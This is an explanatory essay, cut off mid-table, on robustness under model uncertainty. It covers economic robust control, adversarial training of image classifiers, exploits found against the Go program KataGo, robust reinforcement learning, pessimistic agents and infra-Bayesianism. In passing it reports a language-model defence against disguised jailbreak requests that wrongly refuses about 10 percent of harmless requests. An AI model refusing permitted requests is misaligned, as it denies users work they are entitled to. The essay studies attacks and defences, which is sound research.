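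Relative entropy can be a poor guide to which omissions are plausible. Suppose the third hazard really accounts for one event in 10,000. A record of 100 past events would then have a 99 percent chance of not containing it, so this model would be hard to distinguish from the nominal one using the data. Yet the penalty for this model is infinite, because a single occurrence of the hazard would prove the nominal model wrong. Hansen and Sargent mention other measures of distance that a decision maker could use instead. One of them, the Wasserstein distance, depends on how far probability must move between outcomes, so it can be finite even for outcomes that the nominal model excludes. But the designer still has to describe those outcomes and specify how far they are from the others.

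### How large should the set be?

A decision maker who guards against every conceivable model gives up a lot of performance, but guarding only against close neighbours of the nominal model offers little protection. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent use statistical detection theory to decide how much misspecification to fear, given the available data. Their measure is the detection-error probability, the average chance that a statistician using the data to choose between the nominal and worst-case models picks the wrong one. It ranges from zero when the data are conclusive to one half when they are useless.

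In the two-hazard example, the data might be a record of which hazard struck in each past event. The best test between p1 = 0.9 and p1 = 0.7 is wrong 21 percent of the time with 10 events, 12 percent with 20, 3 percent with 50 and about 0.5 percent with 100. A designer with 20 events therefore has reason to fear that p1 is 0.7, but would almost certainly have noticed by 100 events if it were.

If the designer guards against models that would escape detection at least 10 percent of the time, 100 events justify a set that reaches down to p1 of about 0.81. The worst-case split is then 67/33, and the guaranteed loss falls from 1.92 to 1.78. But if the probabilities later reverse, this design loses 2.91 instead of 2.44. A longer record makes the set smaller, which is appropriate if the future resembles the past but leaves the designer more exposed if it doesn't. Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness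 in Macroeconomics* describes detection errors as a way to keep the amount of robustness empirically plausible, which is a more modest aim than finding a set that contains the truth.

Data can refute an uncertainty set but cannot establish that it contains the true system. In model validation, for which Roy Smith and Doyle developed a method in 1992, an engineer asks whether any plant in the set, together with any allowed noise, could have produced the measurements. Suppose the set for the car with cruise control allows each degree of throttle to add between 9 and 11 mph and wind to change the speed by at most 2 mph. Six degrees of throttle on a level road should then produce between 52 and 68 mph. If the car does 50 mph, the set is wrong. If it does 60, the measurement is consistent with the set, but also with a car whose engine loses power on hills, which may be outside the set. Despite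 the name "model validation", passing the test only means that the data have not invalidated the model. With probability models, even refutation is a matter of degree, because a correct model can produce an unlikely run of events.

### Sims's objection

In his comment *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the Princeton economist Christopher Sims objects to this whole approach as a guide for central banks on two main grounds.

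Sims argues that worst-case rules violate principles of rational choice that most policymakers would accept on reflection. If someone applies maxmin to each decision separately, the choices may fit no single set of beliefs and can even lead to a certain loss. For example, a person holds one ticket that pays $100 if a ball is red and another that pays $100 if it is black. The ball must be one or the other, and the person believes the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. Judged alone, each ticket is worth $30 in the worst case, so the person would sell each for $31, giving up a certain $100 for $62. Someone who judges both tickets together will refuse the first sale, so the loss depends on treating each decision in isolation. Sims accepts worst-case methods as shortcuts for generating candidate beliefs, which the policymaker should then examine and discard if they make no sense.

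Sims also criticizes what goes into the set. The robust-control papers on monetary policy he discusses hedge against errors in the coefficients of simplified linear models. They ignore doubts he considers much more important, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run, and whether a central bank that aims for very low inflation could lose control in a deflationary spiral. They all leave out the fact that interest rates can't fall far below zero. Sims warns that the rhetoric of robustness may draw attention away from these inconvenient uncertainties.

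A small example in his comment shows how the form of a model can hide the effect of uncertainty. A policymaker wants a·x to match a target y, but is unsure of the multiplier a. If a has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and y is 2, the best x is 1.6, which is 20 percent lower than if a were known to be 1. But economists often write their models only in terms of deviations from a steady state. When y is at its steady-state value, its deviation is zero, so the best adjustment in the model is also zero, and the 20 percent reduction disappears from the analysis.

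Hansen and Sargent's work answers part of the first criticism well. *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* shows that, for linear models with quadratic objectives, doubt about the model changes only the forecasts, not the optimization step. The decision maker acts like an ordinary optimizer whose forecasts come from a distorted model, which anyone can inspect and judge for plausibility. Their 2023 paper recommends doing so by tracing how the worst-case model changes as the penalty varies. It also argues that too many models lie close to the nominal one for a Bayesian to spread a satisfactory prior over them all, so the alternative that Sims prefers is also incomplete.

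In the hedged two-hazard design, the distorted model is p1 = 0.7, the edge of the set. The designer behaves exactly like someone who is sure of 0.7, which may be hard to defend as a belief. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, found something similar with four models that the European Central Bank used. The policy that minimised the worst result across the four performed only moderately worse on average, but to justify it by their beliefs, policymakers would have to put most of the weight on a single model.

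The criticism about what the set contains has no mathematical answer. It also applies to a Bayesian who leaves out the same possibilities, as Sims implies when he recommends seriously evaluating every kind of model uncertainty, with worst-case calculations as one of the tools.

### When every model in the set is wrong

The maxmin rule treats the models in the set as the only candidates. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision maker who has several scientifically based models, such as rival climate models, but suspects that none of them is correct. The paper calls these models structured and all other probability models unstructured. The opponent can also use unstructured models, subject to a penalty that rises with their distance from the nearest structured one.

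With relative entropy as the distance, the decision maker computes V for each structured model and judges the option by the worst value. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the unstructured models a "protective belt" around the set of structured models. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which the penalty for leaving this set is infinite. They interpret it as the rule of someone who is averse to ambiguity among the structured models but does not fear that all of them are wrong.

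For p1 between 0.7 and 0.95 and θ = 2, this criterion gives a 57/43 split and V = 1.94. The bound now measures entropy from the nearest edge of the set. If the true p1 is 0.6, the expected loss is 1.98 and the bound is 1.99.

| Design | Resources for the first hazard | Expected loss, p1 = 0.9 | Expected loss, p1 = 0.7 | Expected loss, p1 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 75% | 1.60 | 2.13 | 3.73 |
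| Penalty, θ = 2 | 67% | 1.65 | 1.95 | 2.88 |
| Hard set, 0.7 to 0.95 | 60% | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.44 |
| Hard set with penalty | 57% | 1.81 | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Every p1 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The belt also has a limit. One axiom requires the decision maker to be indifferent between two options that give the same result with certainty under every structured model. If every structured model gives a third hazard zero probability, the designer must therefore be indifferent between two designs that differ only in their protection against it, even if the protection is free. Adding one structured model that gives the hazard positive probability is enough to end the indifference. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also note that their main theorem holds without this axiom, in which case an unstructured model that gives the hazard positive probability can have a finite penalty. Both remedies require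 someone to have thought of the third hazard and estimated the harm it would do.

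## Neural networks hardened against specified perturbations

Researchers can train a neural network to withstand one set of perturbations and then test it on others they deliberately left out. Nobody can test a design against a hazard that nobody has thought of, so these experiments are the closest thing, in learned systems, to a direct test of whether protection inside a set creates weakness outside it.

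### Training on the worst change in a set

Slight changes to an image, often too small for people to notice, can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, which is a form of worst-case design. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write it as a search for the network f that minimises

Σ over training images of [ max over r in S of loss(f(x + r), y) ]

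where x is an image, y its correct label, r a change to the image and S the set of allowed changes. For each image, a search procedure looks for the most harmful change in S. Training then adjusts the network to classify the changed image correctly, and the two steps repeat many times.

The result usually carries no guarantee of robustness, even inside S, because the search may miss the worst change. Some methods do prove robustness, but Tramèr and Boneh note that the proved bounds are much weaker than the robustness adversarial training achieves in tests.

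The choice of S excludes many possible changes. An image in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. One common set, called L∞, limits the change to each number, for example to 4/255. It excludes most small rotations and the change of a single pixel from black to white. Another set, L1, limits the sum of all the changes, for example to about 7.8. Neither set contains the other, because this L1 limit allows seven numbers to change from 0 to 1 but does not allow all 3,072 to change by 4/255, which would add up to 48.

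When researchers test a hardened network on perturbations outside its specified set, they should compare it with an ordinary network of the same design. If the hardened network does somewhat better, the protection partly transferred, and if it does no better, hardening gave no protection there. Hardening has created a fragility only if the hardened network does worse. Even then, part of the loss may be general, because hardened networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images.

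### One kind of change at a time

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, hardening each network against one kind of change to the images. They then attacked every network with each kind of change, using 1,000 test images. One kind, L2, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

| Network trained against | Unaltered | L∞ attack | L1 attack | L2 attack |
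|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| L∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

L∞ training gave practically no protection against L1 and L2 attacks, while L1 and L2 training each gave partial protection against the other attack. Protection transferred better on CIFAR10, where L1 training raised accuracy under L∞ attack from zero to 53.4 percent, and L∞ training raised accuracy under L1 attack from zero to 16.4 percent.

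Measured accuracy depends on the attacks used. The L∞ network for digits seemed to keep an accuracy of 67 to 78 percent under L1 and L2 changes when tested with gradient-based attacks, which follow the slope of the network's loss. Gradient-free attacks reduced it to about 15 percent. The network had learned to ignore changes to a pixel below a threshold of 0.3, so its loss was flat there and gradient-based attacks had no direction to follow. Testing with those attacks alone would have suggested that the network's robustness transferred to L1 and L2 changes, when almost none of it did.

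Adding more kinds of change to the set helps, but robustness to one kind can compete with robustness to another. One CIFAR10 network was trained on either an L∞ or an L1 attack for each image, whichever was worse. It classified 61.1 percent of images correctly when the attacker could choose either attack. Separately trained networks suggest that 66.2 percent would be possible if the two kinds of robustness did not compete. Combinations of changes can also fall outside the set. Another network kept 65.7 percent accuracy when the attacker chose between L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts, but only 56.0 percent when the attacker mixed weaker versions of both. Gain and phase margins can similarly mislead control engineers when gain and phase change together.

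These experiments could hardly have detected fragility created by hardening, because in many of them the ordinary network already scored zero and a hardened network could not do worse. A better test would use perturbations that an ordinary network handles fairly well.

### Why fog hurts a hardened network

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested three CIFAR10 networks on 15 corruptions, such as blur, noise and simulated weather, at five levels of severity. One network had ordinary training, one was trained on images with added random noise, and one had adversarial training.

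| Test images | Ordinary network | Trained with random noise | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% |

Both forms of hardening greatly improved accuracy on images with noise and some kinds of blur, but made the networks less accurate than the ordinary one on images with fog or altered contrast. The adversarially trained network did worse on contrast because it was less accurate even on unaltered images. Relative to that baseline, it lost 10 points when contrast changed, while the ordinary network lost 14. Fog, however, lowered its accuracy by 15 points and the ordinary network's by only 6. The network trained with noise lost 22 points to fog and 37 to contrast, so hardening clearly made it more sensitive to both.

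Yin and colleagues explain this by spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness varies across an image. Fine detail has high frequencies, and broad patches of light and dark have low ones. An ordinary network uses both, including fine detail that people can barely see. Noise mostly disturbs the fine detail, so training against it teaches the network to ignore that detail and rely on the broad patches. Fog and contrast changes alter those patches, so the training that protects the network against noise also makes it less accurate on foggy or contrast-shifted images, as the robust-yet-fragile pattern requires.

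Several tests support this explanation. A network with a filter that removed fine detail from its input also did better on noise and worse on fog and contrast. When the team added only very low-frequency noise to the images, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either hardened network.

But frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patches, which carry more of the information in natural images.

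More varied training avoided most of the losses. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, beat ordinary training on 14 of the 15 corruptions, even after the team removed its brightness and contrast changes. It also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. In another test, networks trained on all but one of the corruptions beat the ordinary network on the omitted one in 12 of 13 cases, although some corruptions, such as the various kinds of noise, closely resemble one another.

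### Too much of one defence

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 classes of photographs, varying how strongly they hardened them. They tested the networks with eight kinds of attack, including fog and snow for which a search procedure chooses the most harmful pattern. A score of 100 means a network does about as well against an attack as the best networks trained on that attack.

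| Largest L∞ change in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against six unlisted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

At first, training against the listed L∞ attack also protected the network against the others. Beyond a strength of about 4, further training raised the L∞ score while the average for unlisted attacks fell, so a tester who measured only the L∞ score would have seen the network improve. Raising the gain of the unstable plant with a delayed sensor had a similar effect.

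The general loss of accuracy does not fully explain the fall. The strongest L2 training reduced accuracy on unaltered images even further, to 68.3 percent, but still scored an average of 50.5 against the unlisted attacks. It substantially improved robustness against all of them except fog.

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That is fair when the comparison is with networks trained on each attack, which all score above 80. But even the most heavily hardened L∞ network had more than twice the average score of an ordinary network, although hardening it that much reduced the protection that transferred to other attacks.

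### Go programs that meet a new opponent

Unlike a fixed list of corruptions, an opponent can look for a weakness after the defender has finished training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied this in the board game Go in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, had a known weakness in judging groups of stones that form a ring. An otherwise weak program trained to exploit this weakness beat KataGo in 97 percent of games.

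KataGo's developer then added positions showing the exploit to its training, and the resulting versions defended well against the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents against these versions. One used a variation on the ring to win 75 percent of games against the May 2024 version. Its training took 9 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. It still won 56 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions before each move. Another opponent got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at a lower search setting.

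The team also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly all the earlier opponents, but a new opponent trained with less than 5 percent as much computing power won 81 percent of games against it. A program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, lost 78 percent of games to an opponent trained against it. Amateur players can see how to defend against all these exploits.

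This is strong evidence that the defences did not cover even close variations on the listed exploit, but not that they created the weakness. The opponents from later rounds could also beat earlier, less hardened versions, so the weakness already existed. A win rate against the hardened program alone is not enough to determine whether hardening produced the two-stone trick.

Hardening also gave some protection. The new opponent that won 81 percent of games won only 4 percent when the hardened program searched eight times as many positions. At that level of search, the original exploit had beaten unhardened KataGo 97 percent of the time. But hardening made the program weaker in ordinary play. At the same level of search, unhardened KataGo won 66 percent of its games against the program that had been through nine rounds.

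### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments on images test a wider range of changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests networks hardened against one kind of change on 23 kinds, across six collections of images. *Generalist++* (2025) reports better results on unseen corruptions than other adversarially trained networks, but that comparison doesn't show whether hardening made any of them worse than an ordinary network. The same limitation applies to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which tests detectors of adversarial patches, small areas of an image that an attacker has altered. With one standard form of varied training, a detector was right 86 percent of the time on unseen patches and 78 percent when the images also contained unseen noise.

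Hardening one network can also put others at risk. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that changes designed to fool an adversarially trained network are more likely to fool other networks. An attacker could therefore use a hardened network to design attacks on others, even though the hardened network itself has not become more fragile.

For language models, *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports almost complete transfer between known families of attack. Its defence adjusts selected parts of a model so that it refuses harmful requests. After training only on plainly stated requests, the defence rejected 96.4 percent of attacks on average, compared with 96.6 percent when training also included requests disguised by people or by an automatic search. In both cases it wrongly refused about 10 percent of a set of harmless requests. High averages over known families don't predict how well the defence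 would work against an attacker who adapts to it, as the opponents in Go did.

Robust reinforcement learning applies worst-case design to agents that learn by trial and error. The uncertainty set, or ambiguity set, contains models of how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions. *DR-SAC* (2025) tests a robust method of the same name, which earned 35 percent more reward than its ordinary counterpart when the length of a simulated pendulum changed by 20 percent. In another test, the advantage was almost tenfold when the altered parameters fell by 30 percent.

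Robust agents have a smaller advantage, or none, near the nominal model. In a small artificial problem in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), all the robust agents beat the ordinary one only once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports a similar pattern and notes that choosing the uncertainty set requires some prior knowledge of how the environment will change.

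Widening the uncertainty set helps only up to a point. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a simulated hopping robot whose torso was heavier or lighter than expected. Performance improved as the set's radius grew and stayed good up to a radius of 0.075, but it had declined by the time the radius reached 0.12. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) argue that earlier methods leave "blind spots" because they only approximate the worst case. They report that their method performs better under unfamiliar dynamics.

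*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) reverses the usual approach by starting with a trained agent and looking for the largest set of observation errors that keeps the loss of performance within a chosen limit. The resulting set is uneven because an agent may tolerate a large error in one measurement and hardly any in another. A designer can learn more from this set about where the protection stops, but only for errors in quantities that the agent already observes.

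Most of these papers test their own methods, often by changing properties that designers already expect to vary, such as lengths and masses. They provide good evidence that robustness can extend to larger changes of a familiar kind, but much less evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

### How often hardening makes things worse

The three 2019 image studies report enough figures to count the outcomes. In the table, a difference of less than five points from the ordinary network counts as no protection.

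| Experiment | Comparisons | No protection | Partial transfer | Worse than ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, one kind of training | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Yin and colleagues, adversarial training | 15 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Yin and colleagues, random noise | 15 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Kang and colleagues, average of six attacks | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Hardening made a network worse in five of the 54 comparisons, all from Yin and colleagues. Both of their hardened networks did worse on fog and contrast, and the adversarially trained one also did worse on brightness. Subtracting the general loss of accuracy leaves three cases, which are fog for both networks and contrast for the one trained with noise. These counts can't be used to estimate how common fragility is, because researchers chose the perturbations and many comparisons share a network. In seven of Tramèr and Boneh's 12 comparisons, the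 ordinary network already had zero accuracy, so hardening could not lower it. Kang and colleagues reported averages, which could hide a loss against a single attack.

The Go experiments are an example of partial transfer, since the defences made new attacks harder, but not impossible, to find. The robust agents in *DR-SAC* and the two studies of artificial problems did better than ordinary agents under large perturbations, so none of these studies is an example of hardening creating fragility.

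### Is there a Bode integral for networks?

Bode's integral is a proved trade-off for certain feedback loops. Tramèr and Boneh prove a comparable one for an artificial classification problem. Each example has one strong clue to its label and many weak ones. One attacker can shift all the weak clues slightly, enough to make them point to the wrong label. Another can reverse the strong clue with a single large change.

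A positive example altered by the first attacker is statistically identical to a negative example altered by the second. In both, the strong clue now points to "positive" and the weak clues to "negative". Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so a classifier's accuracies against the two attackers can't add up to more than 100 percent, a total it could reach by always giving the same answer.

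The proof does not carry over to real images. On CIFAR10, the network trained against both L∞ and L1 attacks had accuracies of 65.7 and 62.5 percent, which add up to 128. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their problem is much simpler than real data and suggest only that similar trade-offs may be common with real images.

The results on fog look more like the waterbed effect, because robustness rises at high frequencies and falls at low ones. But these are frequencies across an image, not over time, and Yin and colleagues measured the pattern instead of deriving it from a theorem. AutoAugment is also evidence against a fixed total of robustness, since it improved accuracy on unaltered images and on nearly every corruption. The network trained with it still had weaknesses, including lower robustness than the ordinary network at some frequencies. Neither paper proves that making a network trained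 on real images more robust to one perturbation must make it less robust to another.

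## Would a hedging AI agent be cautious everywhere?

Unlike an image classifier, which has to label every picture it receives, however strange, an AI agent can wait, refuse or ask for help. An agent that hedges might therefore respond to an unfamiliar situation with caution instead of a confident mistake. There is one argument that it always would, and another that it could get into danger without any sign of trouble.

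The argument for caution everywhere has four steps:

1. The agent picks the plan whose worst result is best across all the models it finds plausible.
2. In an unfamiliar situation it has little data, so many models remain plausible.
3. In some of those models, an untried action ends badly.
4. The agent therefore avoids the action or lets someone else decide.

The argument for exposure has three:

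1. The agent calculates its caution from a set of models.
2. A hazard that is missing from every model changes none of its decisions.
3. Nothing in the calculation shows when the real world lies outside the set.

Both arguments describe the same worst-case rule and differ only over which models the uncertainty set contains. An agent following the rule is cautious everywhere only if, for every dangerous action, the set includes a model in which that action turns out badly. If the set omits even one real hazard, the agent is exposed to it. Each argument can therefore be right about a different agent.

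### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn the argument for caution into a theorem. Their agent starts with an enormous list of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Every model has a prior probability, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. At each step the agent does the following:

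- It ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen share β, such as 95 percent.
- It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. This lowest figure is the plan's pessimistic value.
- It draws one world-model and one model of its mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action.

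The mentor is a human or a policy already known to be safe. The mentor also takes over whenever the best pessimistic value is zero, the lowest possible reward. Without a mentor, a pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it would learn little.

Now take any event E that has never happened, such as the agent opening a certain valve. The probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause it is at least

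1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c is a constant that depends on E.

The proof uses an altered copy of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Data from before E therefore cannot change the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is c. As long as the true model keeps a reasonable share of the probability, the copy keeps a share too, and a β close enough to 1 keeps the copy among the models the agent considers. Any plan that immediately causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent picks another action or, if every action scores zero, leaves the choice to the mentor.

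Nobody has to list the valve as a hazard, because the agent's list already contains a twin for every event that a program can recognise within stated limits of time and memory. The second step of the argument for exposure therefore fails for all those events. Cohen and Hutter summarise the agent's behaviour as "pessimists respect precedent". If the mentor opens the valve and the next reward is above zero, that reward rules out the twin, and the agent may open the valve itself from then on.

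In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes.

### Where the precedents stop

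The theorem assumes that the true world-model is on the list. Cohen and Hutter point out that the list could contain every world-model a computer program can approximate, which makes the assumption harmless in principle, but no one could then calculate the agent's beliefs.

A β of 95 percent is also far too low. Suppose the true model has a probability of one half and the twin is a thousand times less probable. To guarantee 99 percent safety, β must be at least 0.999995. At 0.95 the formula gives a number far below zero, so there is no guarantee. If the prior halves a model's probability for each extra binary digit in its description, the designer must halve 1 − β for every digit needed to describe E. For any fixed β, the twins of sufficiently complicated events can therefore drop out of the set, and the agent may be exposed to those events.

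The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid the first accident would also leave the first use of a new medicine to its mentor. Even an unavoidable event can trigger a request for help. The agent's millionth step has never happened before and will happen whichever action the agent takes, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would hand that step to the mentor, even if nothing else about the situation were unusual.

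In the theorem, an event is a feature of the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. If the valve is safe on some days and deadly on others, and nothing in the record distinguishes them, a safe day sets a precedent for a deadly one. The agent also relies on the mentor not to cause the disaster first.

### A parcel, a lake and a bridge

A practical agent would have a much shorter list. Suppose a courier agent has to deliver a parcel in winter. It can cross a frozen lake, take a longer road over a bridge, or stay at home. Its designer worried about the ice but never thought about the bridge.

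| Action | Ice thick | Ice thin | Ice thick, bridge out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lake | 10 | −100 | 10 |
| Take the road | 6 | 6 | −100 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a finite, hand-built set that contains only the first two columns, the worst results are −100 for the lake, 6 for the road and 0 for staying at home. The agent takes the road, and if the bridge is out it loses 100. An agent that trusted the ice would have crossed the lake and earned 10. Hedging against a listed hazard moved the agent towards an unlisted one, even though the agent had calculated that it would earn at least 6. This result depends on the numbers in the table, so the example shows only that it is possible. With other numbers, hedging could just as well have moved the agent away from the danger.

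An entropy penalty changes the result only if the nominal model gives the broken bridge some probability. Suppose the nominal probability of thin ice is 1 percent, and the penalty on an imaginary opponent who distorts the probabilities is θ = 10 per unit of relative entropy. The lake then scores −54, the road 6 and home 0. If the designer gives a broken bridge a probability of one in 1,000, the road's score falls to −31 and the agent stays at home. At one in a million, the road scores 5.6 and the agent takes it again.

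Taking the road would earn the agent 5.9 per trip on average, even if the bridge really were out once in 1,000 trips. By staying at home, the agent gives up that gain to avoid an average loss of about 0.1.

### A model in which anything may happen

The designer could instead add a catch-all model that allows any action to have any result. If the worst possible result is −100, all three actions score −100. The rule can no longer rank them, so staying at home looks no better than crossing thin ice. Critics of worst-case reasoning warn about this paralysis, although the word is slightly misleading because the agent has no more reason to stand still than to do anything else.

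Giving the catch-all only a small share ε of the probability doesn't help. Each action's score becomes

(1 − ε) × old score − 100ε

which leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so the agent still takes the road. A catch-all that treats all actions alike therefore either destroys the ranking or has no effect on it.

A catch-all can produce caution only if it exempts some action. If the designer declares that staying at home always yields 0, the agent stays there once ε exceeds 6/106, or about 5.7 percent. Its caution comes entirely from the designer's claim that home is safe. Cohen and Hutter's gloomy twins similarly exempt actions that have precedents, and the mentor decides when no action is exempt. This catch-all is much more useful because the exempt actions have a history of doing no obvious harm.

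How far an agent should take such pessimism is partly an empirical question. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Chris Gaskett in which learning to maximize the worst possible return did more harm than good.

### Testing the set against data

An agent could also check whether its models still fit its observations. This would answer the third step of the argument for exposure, because a failed check signals that the world lies outside the uncertainty set.

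Bayesian updating alone doesn't provide that signal. The models' probabilities always add up to 1, so they compare the models with one another and can't show that all of them are bad. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives the example of a learner who assumes that coin flips are independent and that only the coin's bias is unknown. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 15 flips the learner gives tails a probability of 65 percent, and the next 16 flips are all heads. It then gives heads 67 percent, and the next 32 are all tails. The learner's predictions never settle on a good approximation.

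A simple separate test, counting the switches between heads and tails, would catch the error. The first 63 flips contain 21 heads and only five switches. If the flips were independent, a sequence with 21 heads would have so few switches less than once in ten billion times, whatever the coin's bias.

In the coin example, the agent can detect the error long before any harm occurs, but in the bridge example it may not be able to. The courier's set predicts a reward of 6 from the road, and the courier may discover the error only by receiving −100. Testing helps when the error first produces harmless signs, such as water on the road, and the agent has a sensor for them. Testing also produces false alarms. A daily test that wrongly rejects a correct set 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of stopping the agent at least once in 100 days. After any alarm, the agent needs a fallback that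 doesn't rely on the models it has just rejected.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The courier's designer could have listed the bridge, but no designer can list an exact model of the whole world. The world contains the agent itself and may contain more complex agents, so an exact model would be too complex for the agent to run. AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor proposed infra-Bayesianism for this situation in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a series of posts that began in 2020.

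An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can specify a few regularities and leave everything else open. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other digits unconstrained. The agent evaluates a plan by its worst expected result across the set, as in maxmin expected utility. The posts call whatever picks that worst case "Murphy". If the agent is unsure which of several hypotheses is right, it can assign them ordinary probabilities.

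Much of the mathematics concerns how to update such sets. In one example, an agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In one world, it earns 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In another, it earns 0.5 whatever it says when the coin shows tails, but when the coin shows heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" earns an average of 0.5 in the first world and 0.75 in the second, while naming the side that shows earns 1 and 0.25. The worst-case rule therefore favours always saying "tails", because its lower average is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

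Suppose the coin then shows heads. An agent that forgets the other outcome sees that either word could score 0, and becomes indifferent between them. The infra-Bayesian rule carries forward the score the agent would have received in each world if the coin had shown tails, so the agent sticks to its plan. Without some rule of this kind, a cautious agent could make a safe plan and abandon it halfway. The rule also answers part of Sims's objection that maxmin leads to inconsistent choices when an agent applies it to each decision separately.

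Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove results about what such an agent can learn. In their framework, a model gives each action a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary may choose from that set based on past events. One of their examples is a household robot, which can model its own movements fairly well with fixed probabilities but needs a set of distributions for people's behaviour.

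Their measure of failure is regret, the amount by which the agent's total reward falls short of

number of rounds × the best worst-case reward in the true model

where a model is true if nature always stays within its sets. Several models can be true at once, and an algorithm with low regret for all of them does about as well as the most optimistic true model promises, or better. For one standard class of problems, in which the agent starts afresh in each episode, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. A hundred times as many episodes therefore reduces the average shortfall per episode to about a tenth.

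This weakens the usual assumption, because a true model no longer has to describe the world exactly. But at least one model in the agent's class must still be true. The catch-all model is always true, but it predicts only that the reward will be no lower than the worst possible, so a guarantee based on it is trivial. If the courier's only informative model predicts that the road always gives a reward of 6, a broken bridge makes that model false, and the guarantee based on it no longer applies.

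Irreversible mistakes are another difficulty. If an early action can permanently ruin all later rewards, a model that guarantees good rewards in every round becomes false once the agent takes that action. Only models that already allow for the ruined state remain true, and they guarantee little. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments for the same reason. Appel and Kosoy's guarantee suits problems in which the agent can recover from its mistakes, which are not the problems where caution matters most.

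### An experiment with a known trap

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on gambling machines with two arms. In their main test, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. These are the only payoffs in a safe world, but in a risky world the better-paying arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000.

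The infra-Bayesian agent considered both kinds of world without giving them probabilities, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent started with a probability that the world was risky. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward an agent lost compared with an agent that knew which world it was in.

| Worlds in the test | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
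|---|---|---|---|
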